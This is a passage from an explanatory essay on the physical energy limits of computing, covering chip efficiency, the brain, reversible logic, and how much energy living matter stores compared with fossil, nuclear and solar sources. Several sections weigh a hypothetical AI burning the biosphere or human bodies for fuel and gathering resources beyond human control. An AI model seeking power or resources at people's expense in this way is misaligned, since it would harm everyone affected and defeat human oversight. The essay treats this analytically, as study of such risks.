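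Chips have steadily become more efficient since then. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency had doubled every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40% a year in 2026. Improvement seems a little slower in the latest chips. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog's summary of figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that operations per watt on 8-bit numbers rose by 47% from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell, and by nearly 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, the generation now reaching data centres. Together, these gains amount to a factor of 2.7 in about four years, or 28% a year. Chips would reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate around 2038 at 40% a year, or in the mid-2040s at 28%.

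Most of this gain is in operations on short numbers. According to NVIDIA, a Rubin chip is nearly nine times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers but only four times as fast on 16-bit ones. If SemiAnalysis is right about the efficiency, the chip draws about 2,300 watts, and a 16-bit operation takes 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. On that estimate, the energy of a 16-bit operation has fallen only from 250 million times the Landauer limit on the H100 to 200 million times on Rubin.

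Advertised gains can be far larger. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims up to 10 or 20 times Hopper's performance per watt for a Blackwell system running particular AI models. Performance there means text produced, which also depends on software, the use of numbers with fewer bits and how fast the chips exchange data. That figure may well matter more to users, but it can't be compared with a minimum energy per operation.

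### The brain's twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature the Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so 20 watts could power at most 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. It is much harder to say how many operations the brain performs, because it has no clock and no list of instructions to count.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to do everything the brain does. One of his methods starts with the synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.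 Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, though he didn't rule out much higher numbers.

| Operations per second that match a brain | Brain's energy per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² J | 670 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 6.7 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 67,000 |

On the middle figure in Carlsmith's range, the brain is 35 times as efficient as an H100 chip, or 86 times if the data centre's overhead is included. On the lowest figure, the H100 is nearly three times as efficient as the brain. Anyone who says that brains are thousands of times more efficient than computers is assuming a figure well above the middle of the range.

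Signalling takes roughly half to three quarters of the brain's energy, and keeping the cells alive and in repair takes the rest. A nerve cell signals by letting charged atoms flow through its membrane, then spends energy pumping them back. In a 2012 energy budget for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, Clare Howarth, Padraig Gleeson and David Attwell attributed about half of the signalling energy to the receiving side of synapses and a fifth to the pulses that travel along nerve fibres. In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert instead divided the energy between communication and computation, and found that the human cortex uses 35 times as much on communication. Chips also use more energy on communication than on computation, but a nerve pulse is only about 0.1 volts high, around the lowest voltage that Ho and colleagues thought a chip could reach.

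### The dispute over Cannell's claim

In a 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is already within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a machine of its kind, even if it is millions of times above the Landauer limit. On his account, a synapse does something closer to an imprecise multiplication than to flipping one bit, and this takes many elementary steps, each with enough energy to be reliable. Sending the result along a wire takes more energy. Cannell modelled the wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which uses at least roughly the Landauer limit to pass the bit to its neighbour. Over the distances in a brain, this adds up to roughly what the brain uses.

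Critics with a background in physics objected mainly to the tile model. Moving a bit does not erase it, so Landauer's argument sets no minimum energy per millimetre. A pulse of light in a glass fibre travels kilometres with modest losses, and a good cable also carries signals using far less energy than the tile model allows. Cannell's defence is that low-loss cables and fibres are too thick for a brain, which has to fit an enormous number of connections into a skull. Thin wires do lose energy at about the rate he calculated.

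The two sides differ partly over what "limit" means. Physics allows something much better than a brain, as the critics say, but Cannell may still be right about compact machines that discard their charge after every step. Ho and colleagues' estimate gives him some support, since 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule is only about six times what a brain achieves by Carlsmith's middle estimate. But Carlsmith's estimates span far more than a factor of six, so the agreement could be luck.

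The thread also debated whether any of this matters for AI. Cannell reasoned that if the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could improve a millionfold after matching it. If the brain were near the limit, an AI would have to grow mainly by using more power. One critic answered that efficiency doesn't matter, because whoever builds a powerful AI can buy more electricity. Ho and colleagues' prices support this for 2023, when an H100 cost $30,000 and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. Cannell agreed that energy wouldn't hold back the first such systems, but expected it to limit their growth later. A reader took his numbers to imply a ceiling of about a billion brain-equivalents until the machines could expand the world's energy supply. The critic doubted that this would be much comfort, since well-coordinated minds could be beyond human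 control long before they numbered a billion.

### Computers made of neurons

If brains are so efficient, a machine might want living matter as a processor instead of a fuel. Several companies already sell small versions of this. Cortical Labs, in Melbourne, makes the CL1, which Notebookcheck's *CL1 wetware computer plays Doom* describes as a silicon chip joined to about 800,000 human neurons grown in a laboratory. In August 2026 the company and its partners showed a rack of 20 in Singapore. According to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, each unit draws about 25 watts and a full rack 800 to 1,000. (The article first gave the rack's power as that of a single unit, an error that also appeared elsewhere, and later corrected it.)

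The device uses 25 watts, which is little for a server but more than a human brain uses, even though the brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons. At the brain's power use per neuron, the device's 800,000 neurons would need about 0.2 milliwatts. Nearly all the power therefore goes to the electronics and to the pumps, gas mixing, filters and temperature control that keep the cells alive for up to six months. The 25 watts do not include the energy needed to make the nutrient fluid.

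Tom's Hardware reports that Hon Weng Chong, the company's founder, has said the CL1 needs less energy than a handheld calculator. That could be true of the neurons alone, but the whole machine draws 30 watts by Chong's own figure in Information Age, thousands of times more than a calculator. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that offers remote access to 16 small clumps of brain tissue, claims to use about a million times less energy than digital chips. On Carlsmith's figures, even a whole human brain falls well short of that advantage. It is about 8,600 times more energy-efficient than an H100 if we take the highest of his figures and add a data centre's overhead to the chip's energy use.

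How much computing these devices can do per joule is still unknown. Cortical Labs' cultures have learned to play the video games *Pong* and *Doom* in a limited way, but The Next Web found no benchmark or workload comparison in the Singapore announcement. Live in the Future's *Singapore's Biological Data Center Has 16 Million Living Neurons* calculates that matching the number of neurons in one brain would take 5,375 such racks, which would draw around 5 megawatts at 800 to 1,000 watts each. Each unit exchanges signals with its 800,000 neurons through only 59 electrodes. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) put the technology years or decades away from challenging ordinary chips, and Chong says it is not meant to replace them. The partners still plan a site with about 1,000 units.

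Life support need not be this wasteful. A human body uses about 100 watts in total, five times what its brain uses, and larger tissue cultures could share pumps. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, all living human brains together do several hundred times as much computing as the AI data centres of 2025 could. An AI might benefit from that if it could run its own programs on them, but nobody knows how to do this. It would then have to keep the brains alive and fed, which would add to its energy needs.

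### What one gigawatt runs

A gigawatt is roughly the capacity of the largest AI data centres in 2026. The number of brain-scale systems it could run depends on the chips, but much more on which estimate in Carlsmith's range is used. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips work out at 1.6 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, counting all the site's power. This figure is optimistic because the chips alone, at 2,300 watts each, would take 92 of the 100 megawatts, so they probably could not all run at full speed at once. The H100 and chip-limit columns include Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.44.

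| Operations per second per system | H100 | Rubin, NVIDIA's figures | Ho and colleagues' chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 58 million | 160 million | 12 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 580,000 | 1.6 million | 120 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 5,800 | 16,000 | 1.2 million |

The same gigawatt would supply 50 million human brains, or 10 million people with their bodies.

Counting operations leaves out memory, which matters a lot for today's chips. Cannell estimated that one chip has about a thousandth of the memory needed for a brain-sized network. About a thousand chips would have to work together, and they could run about a thousand copies of the network at once. He put the power at about a kilowatt per copy, or a million copies per gigawatt, which is close to the middle row for present chips. Running only one copy would waste most of that power. Shorter numbers could reduce the energy needed. AI models often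 work well with them, and by NVIDIA's figures Rubin performs nearly nine times as many operations per joule on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

If every person alive had one brain-scale system, there would be about 8.3 billion systems, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second. On H100s, they would draw about 14,000 gigawatts, roughly four times the world's present electricity generation. At Ho and colleagues' chip limit, they would need about 70 gigawatts, not much more than the 55 gigawatts that the world's data centres averaged in 2025.

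## Computing with less than the erasure minimum

The Landauer limit applies only to erasures, and reversible computing avoids most of them by using steps that can run backwards. Engineers have begun to build chips on this principle, but none is yet anywhere near the limit.

### A gate that keeps its inputs

Ordinary chips calculate with gates, small circuits that typically take in two bits and give out one. An AND gate gives out 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the output is 0, the inputs may have been 00, 01 or 10, and there is no way to work out which. When all four pairs of inputs are equally likely, the inputs hold two bits of information and the output holds only 0.81. The gate loses the other 1.19 bits, so it releases at least 1.19 times the Landauer limit as heat.

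The Toffoli gate does the same job reversibly. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. A second pass through the gate restores all three bits. With enough blank bits, Toffoli gates can carry out any calculation that ordinary gates can. A gate need not be reversible for every possible input. *Back to the Future* (2018) describes an OR gate that is reversible as long as the bit that receives the answer starts at 0.

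Gates like these leave a trail of extra bits. If the machine keeps them all, its memory fills up, and if it erases them, the heat comes back. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way out, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a machine has to work out whether three bits *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1. It starts with two blank workspace bits, *v* and *w*, and a blank bit for the answer:

1. Apply the Toffoli gate to *a*, *b* and *v*, so that *v* becomes *a* AND *b*.
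2. Apply it to *v*, *c* and *w*, so that *w* becomes 1 only if all three inputs are 1.
3. Copy *w* into the answer bit.
4. Repeat step 2, which returns *w* to 0.
5. Repeat step 1, which returns *v* to 0.

The machine ends with its inputs, the answer and a blank workspace, without having erased anything. It can clear the workspace by retracing its steps because the inputs are still in memory and determine what each workspace bit holds.

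Bennett proved that the method works for any program. The number of erasures then depends on the length of the input and the answer, not on the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps and a one-bit answer may need very few.

### More memory, more steps, less speed

The example took five steps instead of two. In general, running a program forwards and then backwards roughly doubles the number of steps. The basic method also needs a record of every step, so a trillion-step program would need workspace for about a trillion records. A programmer can save memory by clearing the workspace at intervals and recalculating intermediate results later, but that takes more steps. *RENESIS* (2026) describes a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and, for each circuit, compares this overhead with the energy recovered.

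A reversible program saves no energy on an ordinary chip, which loses the energy stored on its wires whatever program it runs. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* points out that logical reversibility does not determine whether a computation dissipates energy. A different kind of circuit, called adiabatic logic, raises and lowers the voltage gradually instead of abruptly and returns most of the charge to the power supply.

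The saving depends on speed. Suppose a wire has capacitance *C* and resistance *R*, and the supply raises it steadily to voltage *V* over a time *t* much longer than *RC*. A charge *CV* flows in that time, so the current is *CV*/*t*, and the heat is

*Q* = (*CV*/*t*)² × *R* × *t* = (*RC*/*t*) × *CV*²

Charging the wire abruptly releases ½*CV*² as heat. Raising the voltage gradually over 20 times *RC* releases a tenth as much, and doubling that time halves the heat.

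Reversible logic is useful even in chips that operate far above the Landauer limit. The supply can lower a wire's voltage gradually only if another signal still indicates whether the wire is charged. If a gate has erased that information, the wire discharges abruptly and loses far more energy than *kT* ln 2.

A chip of this kind that runs at half speed uses half the energy per operation and a quarter of the power. Two such chips do as much work as one at full speed, for half the power. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), this suits AI because AI calculations often run on many processors in parallel. The same article describes a 2022 analysis in which Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated exactly how a reversible computer's heat output falls with its speed and found that the computer must always emit some heat. Saving energy this way also requires more chips, and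 therefore more material to make them. A chip that runs too slowly loses more energy through leakage in its transistors than it saves.

### Chips that reuse their energy

Earley is now chief technology officer of Vaire Computing, a London company that has built a reversible test chip called Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

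Vaire's white paper, *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, defines the recovery factor as the energy that drives the logic in each cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. An ordinary chip loses all of this energy, so its factor is 1. *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, Quantum Zeitgeist's summary of a trade-press report, gives Earley's figures for the Ice River chip at 500 million cycles a second as 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for a logic circuit. These factors correspond to recovering about 44% and 29% of the energy. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, or 50%.

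Accounts differ on whether the logic circuit was an adder or a shift register, which passes bits along without calculating anything. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic simple and worked mostly on the resonator, the part that stores the recovered energy between steps. The team intends to concentrate on the logic in a second chip.

All these measurements are Vaire's own. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* in May that the company expected to halve the electricity needed for many computations, and that nobody had independently verified its results. Even if the factor of 1.41 is accurate, it equals only about one year of ordinary progress in AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates improve by roughly 40% a year. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology is slow and will take a long time to become mainstream. Erik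 DeBenedictis of the company Zettaflops thought Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples. The same source cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones. A chip 4,000 times as efficient as the H100 would still use about 60,000 times the Landauer limit per operation. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, Peddie calls the company's early silicon a proof of concept.

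Academic designs look better, but mostly in simulation. *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) presents adiabatic gates designed for a 16-nanometre manufacturing process. The best single gates used 3.83 times less energy than ordinary ones, and an adder used up to 5.3 times less, apparently in simulation. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulated the same type of logic and traced the remaining losses to three causes, including needless recharging of a gate's output. A more ambitious circuit in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) would pass on 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, a recovery factor of 30, though this also seems to be a modelled result.

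Experimenters have gone below the Landauer limit only with very simple devices. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) describes an experiment by Orlov and colleagues on a memory element made of one capacitor and one resistor. They copied a bit into it and reversibly removed the copy, releasing less heat than the limit at up to about 15 million cycles a second. *Back to the Future* reports that Vasili Semenov and colleagues got below the limit with superconducting devices. These results confirm that the limit doesn't apply to reversible steps. It is still unknown whether a whole computer could work this way.

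### Errors still need erasing

Running a program backwards undoes only what the program did. If heat or a stray particle of radiation flips a bit, retracing the steps won't flip it back.

A simple way to correct errors is to store each bit three times and go by the majority. If the copies are 101, the machine changes the middle one to 1. But copies that were already 111 also end up as 111, so the correction takes different states to the same state, which makes it irreversible. The machine can keep a record of which copy was wrong, but like Maxwell's demon it eventually has to erase its records. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on the far future of civilisations, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) conclude that even a machine at the limits of physics would have to perform some irreversible operations.

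The minimum energy needed to erase a record of errors can be tiny. If one bit in a million is wrong, at random, the pattern of errors contains about 0.00002 bits of information for each bit checked, so erasing it takes at least 1/47,000 of the Landauer limit per bit checked.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that errors also determine the speed at which a computer loses the least energy. When a step takes time *t*, friction-like losses fall as *A*/*t*. If errors occur at a steady rate, correcting them adds *Bt*. The total, *A*/*t* + *Bt*, is lowest when *t* = √(*A*/*B*). If steps take any longer, the extra energy spent correcting errors exceeds the energy saved on friction.

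### Computing in the cold

Cooling makes errors rarer. Halving the temperature squares the chance that heat pushes a bit over a barrier, so a chance of one in a million becomes one in a trillion.

Cold also lowers the Landauer limit, and a short calculation shows why refrigeration on Earth cancels the saving. Moving heat *Q* from a computer at temperature *T*₁ to surroundings at *T*₂ takes at least *Q*(*T*₂/*T*₁ − 1) of work. For one erasure, *Q* is *kT*₁ ln 2, and heat and work together come to

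*kT*₁ ln 2 + *kT*₁ ln 2 × (*T*₂/*T*₁ − 1) = *kT*₂ ln 2

which is the limit at the temperature of the surroundings. At 4 kelvin, where many superconducting circuits work, even an ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin needs 74 joules to remove one joule of heat, and real refrigerators need several times as much. Such a circuit has to release at least 75 times less heat than a room-temperature one before it saves any energy.

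In space, a machine could radiate its heat into the sky, where the background radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 3 kelvin. But cold surfaces radiate very little. A square metre gives off up to about 460 watts at 300 kelvin, but only 0.046 watts at 30 kelvin. Since erasing a bit takes a tenth as much energy at 30 kelvin, a machine at that temperature would need a thousand times the radiating area to erase bits at the same rate as one at 300 kelvin.

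### Should a civilisation save its energy?

The background radiation cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below a final temperature of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by the expansion. At the Landauer limit, a joule would then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. They suggest that a civilisation wanting as much computing as possible would collect resources early, shut down almost everything and wait. By their figures, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, could power more computing than the observable universe could today.

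They call this waiting aestivation, after an animal's sleep through a hot summer, and offer it as a reason why astronomers see no aliens. They think a more realistic plan is to start computing at around 10⁻⁸ kelvin, after about 270 billion years. Below that temperature, quantum effects would cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling would no longer help prevent them.

Bennett and colleagues object that the quantity to count is negentropy, not energy, because erasing uses up negentropy. Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum for its energy, and one bit of it erases one bit of memory at any temperature. A civilisation can put the entropy from erasing into its own matter, although Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that it must go into the background radiation.

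Two blocks of rock make the point. Suppose one is at 400 kelvin and the other at 200, and that each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An ideal engine between them can power erasures, passing its waste heat to the cooler block, until both are at 300 kelvin. The blocks' entropy rises by

1,000 × ln(300² / (400 × 200)) = 118 joules per kelvin

which is enough to erase 1.2 × 10²⁵ bits. The temperature of the sky doesn't come into the calculation, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

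Waiting helps only after these differences have run out. When all of a civilisation's matter is at one temperature, the sky is the only colder place left, and the civilisation can perform more erasures as the sky cools. Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, it could enclose some of the background radiation and use it as a new store of negentropy. It would have a reason to wait only after taking control of all the matter it could reach. They acknowledge that their model of the background radiation is crude and that a better one might undermine both arguments.

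Bennett and colleagues have the stronger case for the present universe, which is full of temperature differences. The nearest large one is between the hot Sun and the cold sky. But both papers imply that a machine that wanted unlimited computing would have a reason to gather resources early. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to expand first and wait afterwards, and Bennett and colleagues find that the cooling sky is an extra incentive to take control of matter, even inert matter.

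### Limits on speed

Physics also limits how fast a computer can run, and some very large numbers in discussions of future machines come from this limit. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives the least time in which a system with energy *E* can change into a clearly different state:

*t* ≥ π*ħ*/2*E*

One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ changes a second, about six billion billion times the H100's operations per second.

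In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter with all its mass available as energy. By *E* = *mc*², that is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In one version, the kilogram is compressed into a black hole, which would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, having performed about 10³² operations.

The theorem concerns the energy a system contains, not the energy it uses up. A pendulum needs energy to swing but loses only what friction takes. Similarly, a reversible computer could go through many states with the same energy. In an example from Sandberg and colleagues, a system with only the typical thermal energy *kT* at the final temperature of the universe would take over a hundred billion years to change state. But the mass of the hardware counts as energy too, and even a single electron has enough to allow a change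 every 2 × 10⁻²¹ seconds. Lloyd's numbers therefore show how fast matter might compute, but they don't mean that a machine would have to consume a kilogram of it.

### Efficiency and total energy use

A machine can reduce the energy of a given calculation by avoiding erasures, by running more slowly on more hardware, and by preventing errors. It can't reduce the energy to zero, but nobody has found a minimum below which intelligence itself is impossible. The number of watts a machine of a certain ability needs depends on its hardware, its programs and its speed.

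Greater efficiency need not reduce total energy use. If the chips in a one-gigawatt machine become a thousand times more efficient, the machine needs only one megawatt for a fixed task, but it may keep using the full gigawatt if more computing is always useful. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Data centres seem to be following the same pattern, since their electricity use keeps growing while AI chips improve.

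Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. If that is right, a machine might well seek more energy even if it needed very little. But greater efficiency would not make living matter a better fuel, because it would increase the computing done per joule by the same factor for sunlight and wood.

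## How much energy living matter holds compared with other sources

All living matter on Earth stores about 2 × 10²² joules. That energy would run today's computers for thousands of years, but the Earth absorbs as much from the Sun in about two days. The estimate is the mass of carbon in living things multiplied by the energy released when each kilogram of that carbon burns.

### Counting the carbon

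Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, drew on hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of all living things. They measured only carbon, because total weight depends heavily on how much water an organism contains. Their estimate was about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* uses as the reference figure.

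Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, about 70% of it in stems and tree trunks. More than half of all living carbon is therefore in wood or similar material. Bacteria come second with 70 billion tonnes, mostly deep underground or below the seabed. Animals hold about 2 billion tonnes, including 0.06 billion in people.

The figure for plants is the most reliable. Researchers can check government reports of forest area and density against satellite measurements of tree height or stem counts, and Bar-On and colleagues put the uncertainty at a factor of only 1.2. The figure for bacteria could be ten times too high or too low, because few people have sampled the deep rock and sediment where most of them live. Earlier estimates for microbes under the seabed fell about a hundredfold as researchers collected more samples. The uncertainty for the whole census is a factor of 1.7, giving a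 range of 320 to 940 billion tonnes. Much of that range comes from microbes that would be very hard to collect as fuel.

The census leaves out dead matter. Soil and peat contain more carbon than all living things, though that carbon is thinly spread and mixed with minerals. A machine that burned forests could also burn peat.

### From carbon to joules

Glucose is 40% carbon, so its 16,000 joules per gram come to 40,000 joules per gram of carbon, or 40 million per kilogram. Completely dry wood gives nearly the same answer, since it is about half carbon and releases a little under 20 million joules per kilogram. (Ordinary firewood yields nearer 15 million because it still contains some water.) The total is

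5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 4 × 10⁷ joules per kg = 2.2 × 10²² joules

With the census's uncertainty, the true figure probably lies between 1.3 and 3.7 × 10²² joules.

An earlier estimate, in *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015), was slightly lower. The paper compares the Earth to a battery that plants charged slowly over hundreds of millions of years and that people are now draining fast. It also starts from 550 billion tonnes of carbon but counts 35 million joules per kilogram, which gives 1.9 × 10²² joules. The agreement is partly luck, because the paper's 550 billion tonnes were nearly all plants, whereas Bar-On and colleagues found fewer plants and more microbes.

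Schramski and colleagues also estimated that living things contained about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon 2,000 years ago, so people have since removed about 45% of it. Most of the loss came from changes in land use, such as clearing forest for fields. So although people also burned a lot of wood, the largest destruction of living matter in recorded history was mainly a side effect of taking land.

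The same paper comes closer to claim 1, that nothing else can replace living matter as a source of energy, than any of the AI writers do. It argues that living biomass has no substitute because people eat it, because it keeps the climate livable and maintains the cycles of water and nutrients, and because people need it to obtain every other kind of energy. All of this is true of people, and indirectly of AI in 2026, because the people who build the chips and run the power stations have to eat. But a machine that could maintain itself would not need food, so the argument would no longer apply to it.

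### Two days of sunlight

Sunlight arrives at the top of the atmosphere at 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole globe, day and night. Over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres, this comes to about 173,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). The Earth reflects roughly 30% of it and absorbs about 122,000 TW. Clamons's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* gives almost exactly the absorbed figure as the total sunlight that reaches the planet, but its own figure of 340 watts per square metre implies the higher total.

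At 122,000 TW, the Earth absorbs the energy content of all living matter in

2.2 × 10²² ÷ 1.22 × 10¹⁷ = 180,000 seconds

or 50 hours. The uncertainty in the census stretches this to anything from a little over one day to three and a half.

People used 177,000 TWh of primary energy in 2024, or 6.4 × 10²⁰ joules. Living matter holds about 35 years' worth at that rate. Sunlight delivers a year's worth of human energy use in about 90 minutes, according to *Solar-driven water-splitting provides a solution to the energy problem underpinning climate change*. At their 2025 average of 55 gigawatts, the world's data centres would take more than 12,000 years to use the energy stored in living matter, if they could convert it without loss.

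The biosphere holds enough energy to run a machine for twelve thousand years, so the amount is trivial only for a much larger machine. One that ran on 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would use up all living matter in about seven months. A machine small enough to run on the biosphere for thousands of years could run just as well on a few thousand square kilometres of solar panels.

### A square metre of biosphere

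Nate Soares, whose parable has an AI burn the biosphere, recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. He warned that he was working from memory and hadn't done the calculation for years.

He was about right for land. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that living matter on land contains 470 billion tonnes of carbon. Spread over 149 trillion square metres, that is 3.2 kilograms of carbon per square metre, which holds 126 million joules. According to Clamons, the atmosphere absorbs or reflects roughly half of the incoming sunlight, so about 170 watts per square metre reach the ground, or 15 million joules over 24 hours. Burning all the living matter on an average square metre of land would therefore release as much energy as that square metre receives from eight to nine days of sunlight.

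The sea holds only 6 billion tonnes of living carbon, or 17 grams per square metre, and burning it would release about as much energy as an hour of sunlight delivers. Yet marine organisms capture around 50 billion tonnes of carbon each year, nearly as much as land plants do. Most of those that capture it are single cells, which other organisms eat within days. The organisms capturing carbon contain about a billion tonnes of it at any time, so the sea replaces its stock of them roughly once a week, while a forest accumulates wood for decades.

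Averaged over the whole planet, living matter, including underground microbes, holds 43 million joules per square metre, or about three days of sunlight at ground level. (The earlier figure of two days counted all absorbed sunlight, including the part that warms the air and never reaches the ground.) Soares's factor of ten is therefore about three times too high for the whole biosphere.

The energy stored in living matter varies widely around the average. Many deserts have almost nothing to burn. Each square metre of a dense forest can hold 20 kilograms of carbon and about 800 million joules, as much energy as sunlight delivers to the same area in nearly eight weeks. Most of the living matter an AI could use as fuel is in forests, which cover less than a third of the land.

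### The energy in human bodies

The census figure for the carbon in all human bodies is 0.06 billion tonnes, assuming an average weight of 50 kilograms across adults and children. At 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon, those bodies hold 2.4 × 10¹⁸ joules.

Calculating from the body's composition gives a higher number. A 70-kilogram adult might have 14 kilograms of fat, at 39 million joules per kilogram, and 11 kilograms of protein, at 24 million. The total is about 800 million joules, as much as in 50-odd kilograms of firewood. If all 8.3 billion people were adults of this build, they would hold 6.7 × 10¹⁸ joules. Many are smaller or thinner, so the true figure is probably between this estimate and the lower one.

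The Earth absorbs that much sunlight in 20 to 55 seconds. The same energy, again assuming no losses, would supply the world's present energy use for one to four days, or the data centres of 2025 for one to four years. Human bodies hold about a nine-thousandth of the living carbon in the census, so an AI that burned the biosphere would gain practically nothing by including people. It would get more energy from livestock, which hold nearly twice as much carbon.

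A human body, like those in the pods of *The Matrix*, gives off about 100 watts. Everyone alive today gives off about 830 gigawatts in total, fifteen times what data centres use. But all of that energy comes from food, so whoever runs the pods has to supply at least as much energy as the bodies give off.

### Stocks that a machine could use instead

Comparing wood with uranium or hot rock requires a common measure. *Quantifying global exergy resources* (Hermann, 2006) uses exergy, the work that a resource could in theory yield given the conditions around it. Exergy is similar to free energy, but its definition includes the surroundings. Matter has exergy when it differs from its environment, for instance because it is hotter (physical), can react with the air (chemical) or has nuclei that can split or join (nuclear). Wood can in theory yield nearly all its energy as work, while rock at 200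 °C can yield at most 39% of its heat as work when the ground above it is at 15 °C.

The table gives the total energy in each stock, before any of these losses.

| Stock | Joules | Compared with living matter |
|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 2.4–6.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1/9,000 to 1/3,000 |
| Uranium, in ordinary reactors | 7.4 × 10²¹ | one third |
| Living matter | 2.2 × 10²² | 1 |
| Fossil fuels, recoverable | under 4 × 10²² | up to 2 times |
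| Fossil fuels, including potential reserves | 2.1 × 10²³ | 10 times |
| Uranium, with recycling | 2.2 × 10²³ | 10 times |
| Thorium | 5 × 10²³ | 20 times |
| Deuterium in seawater | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 700 million times |

The two rows for fossil fuels come from different ways of counting. Schramski and colleagues counted only what people can recover with a net gain in energy and a profit, which they put at less than 4 × 10²² joules. The higher figure is a sum from a table in the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists. The table, in the section *Primary energy resource potentials, supply chain and conversion technologies*, includes potential reserves. More than half of the total is coal. The sum leaves out methane frozen into sediments, which would add at least 6 × 10²² joules, nearly three times the energy in living matter.

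Even the lower figure suggests that fossil fuels could provide more energy than the biosphere, though not overwhelmingly more. They also come in concentrated deposits, and people have already built the mines, pipelines and power stations to use them. The air holds enough oxygen to burn either wood or coal. Burning every living thing would use a little over a thousandth of it.

According to the IPCC's 2007 figures, uranium is the only major fuel that holds less energy than living matter, and only if machines use it as inefficiently as most reactors do now. An ordinary reactor gets most of its energy from uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Other reactor designs turn the common form, uranium-238, into plutonium and split that too. The IPCC estimated that this kind of recycling would make thirty times as much energy available from uranium. Splitting a kilogram of uranium completely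 releases 8 × 10¹³ joules, as much as burning about 5,400 tonnes of firewood.

Thorium needs similar treatment before it can split. Geologists estimate, mostly from old and limited surveys, that known or likely deposits hold about 6 million tonnes of it. The figure in the table assumes that a reactor could split every atom. Schramski and colleagues give 5 × 10²³ joules for all recoverable nuclear fuel, which is the same order of magnitude.

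About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A cubic metre of seawater contains 35 grams of it. If that deuterium fused completely into helium and ordinary hydrogen, it would release about 1.2 × 10¹³ joules, as much as burning 800 tonnes of firewood. At that rate, the deuterium in less than two cubic kilometres of seawater could release as much energy as all living matter holds, and the oceans contain more than a billion cubic kilometres.

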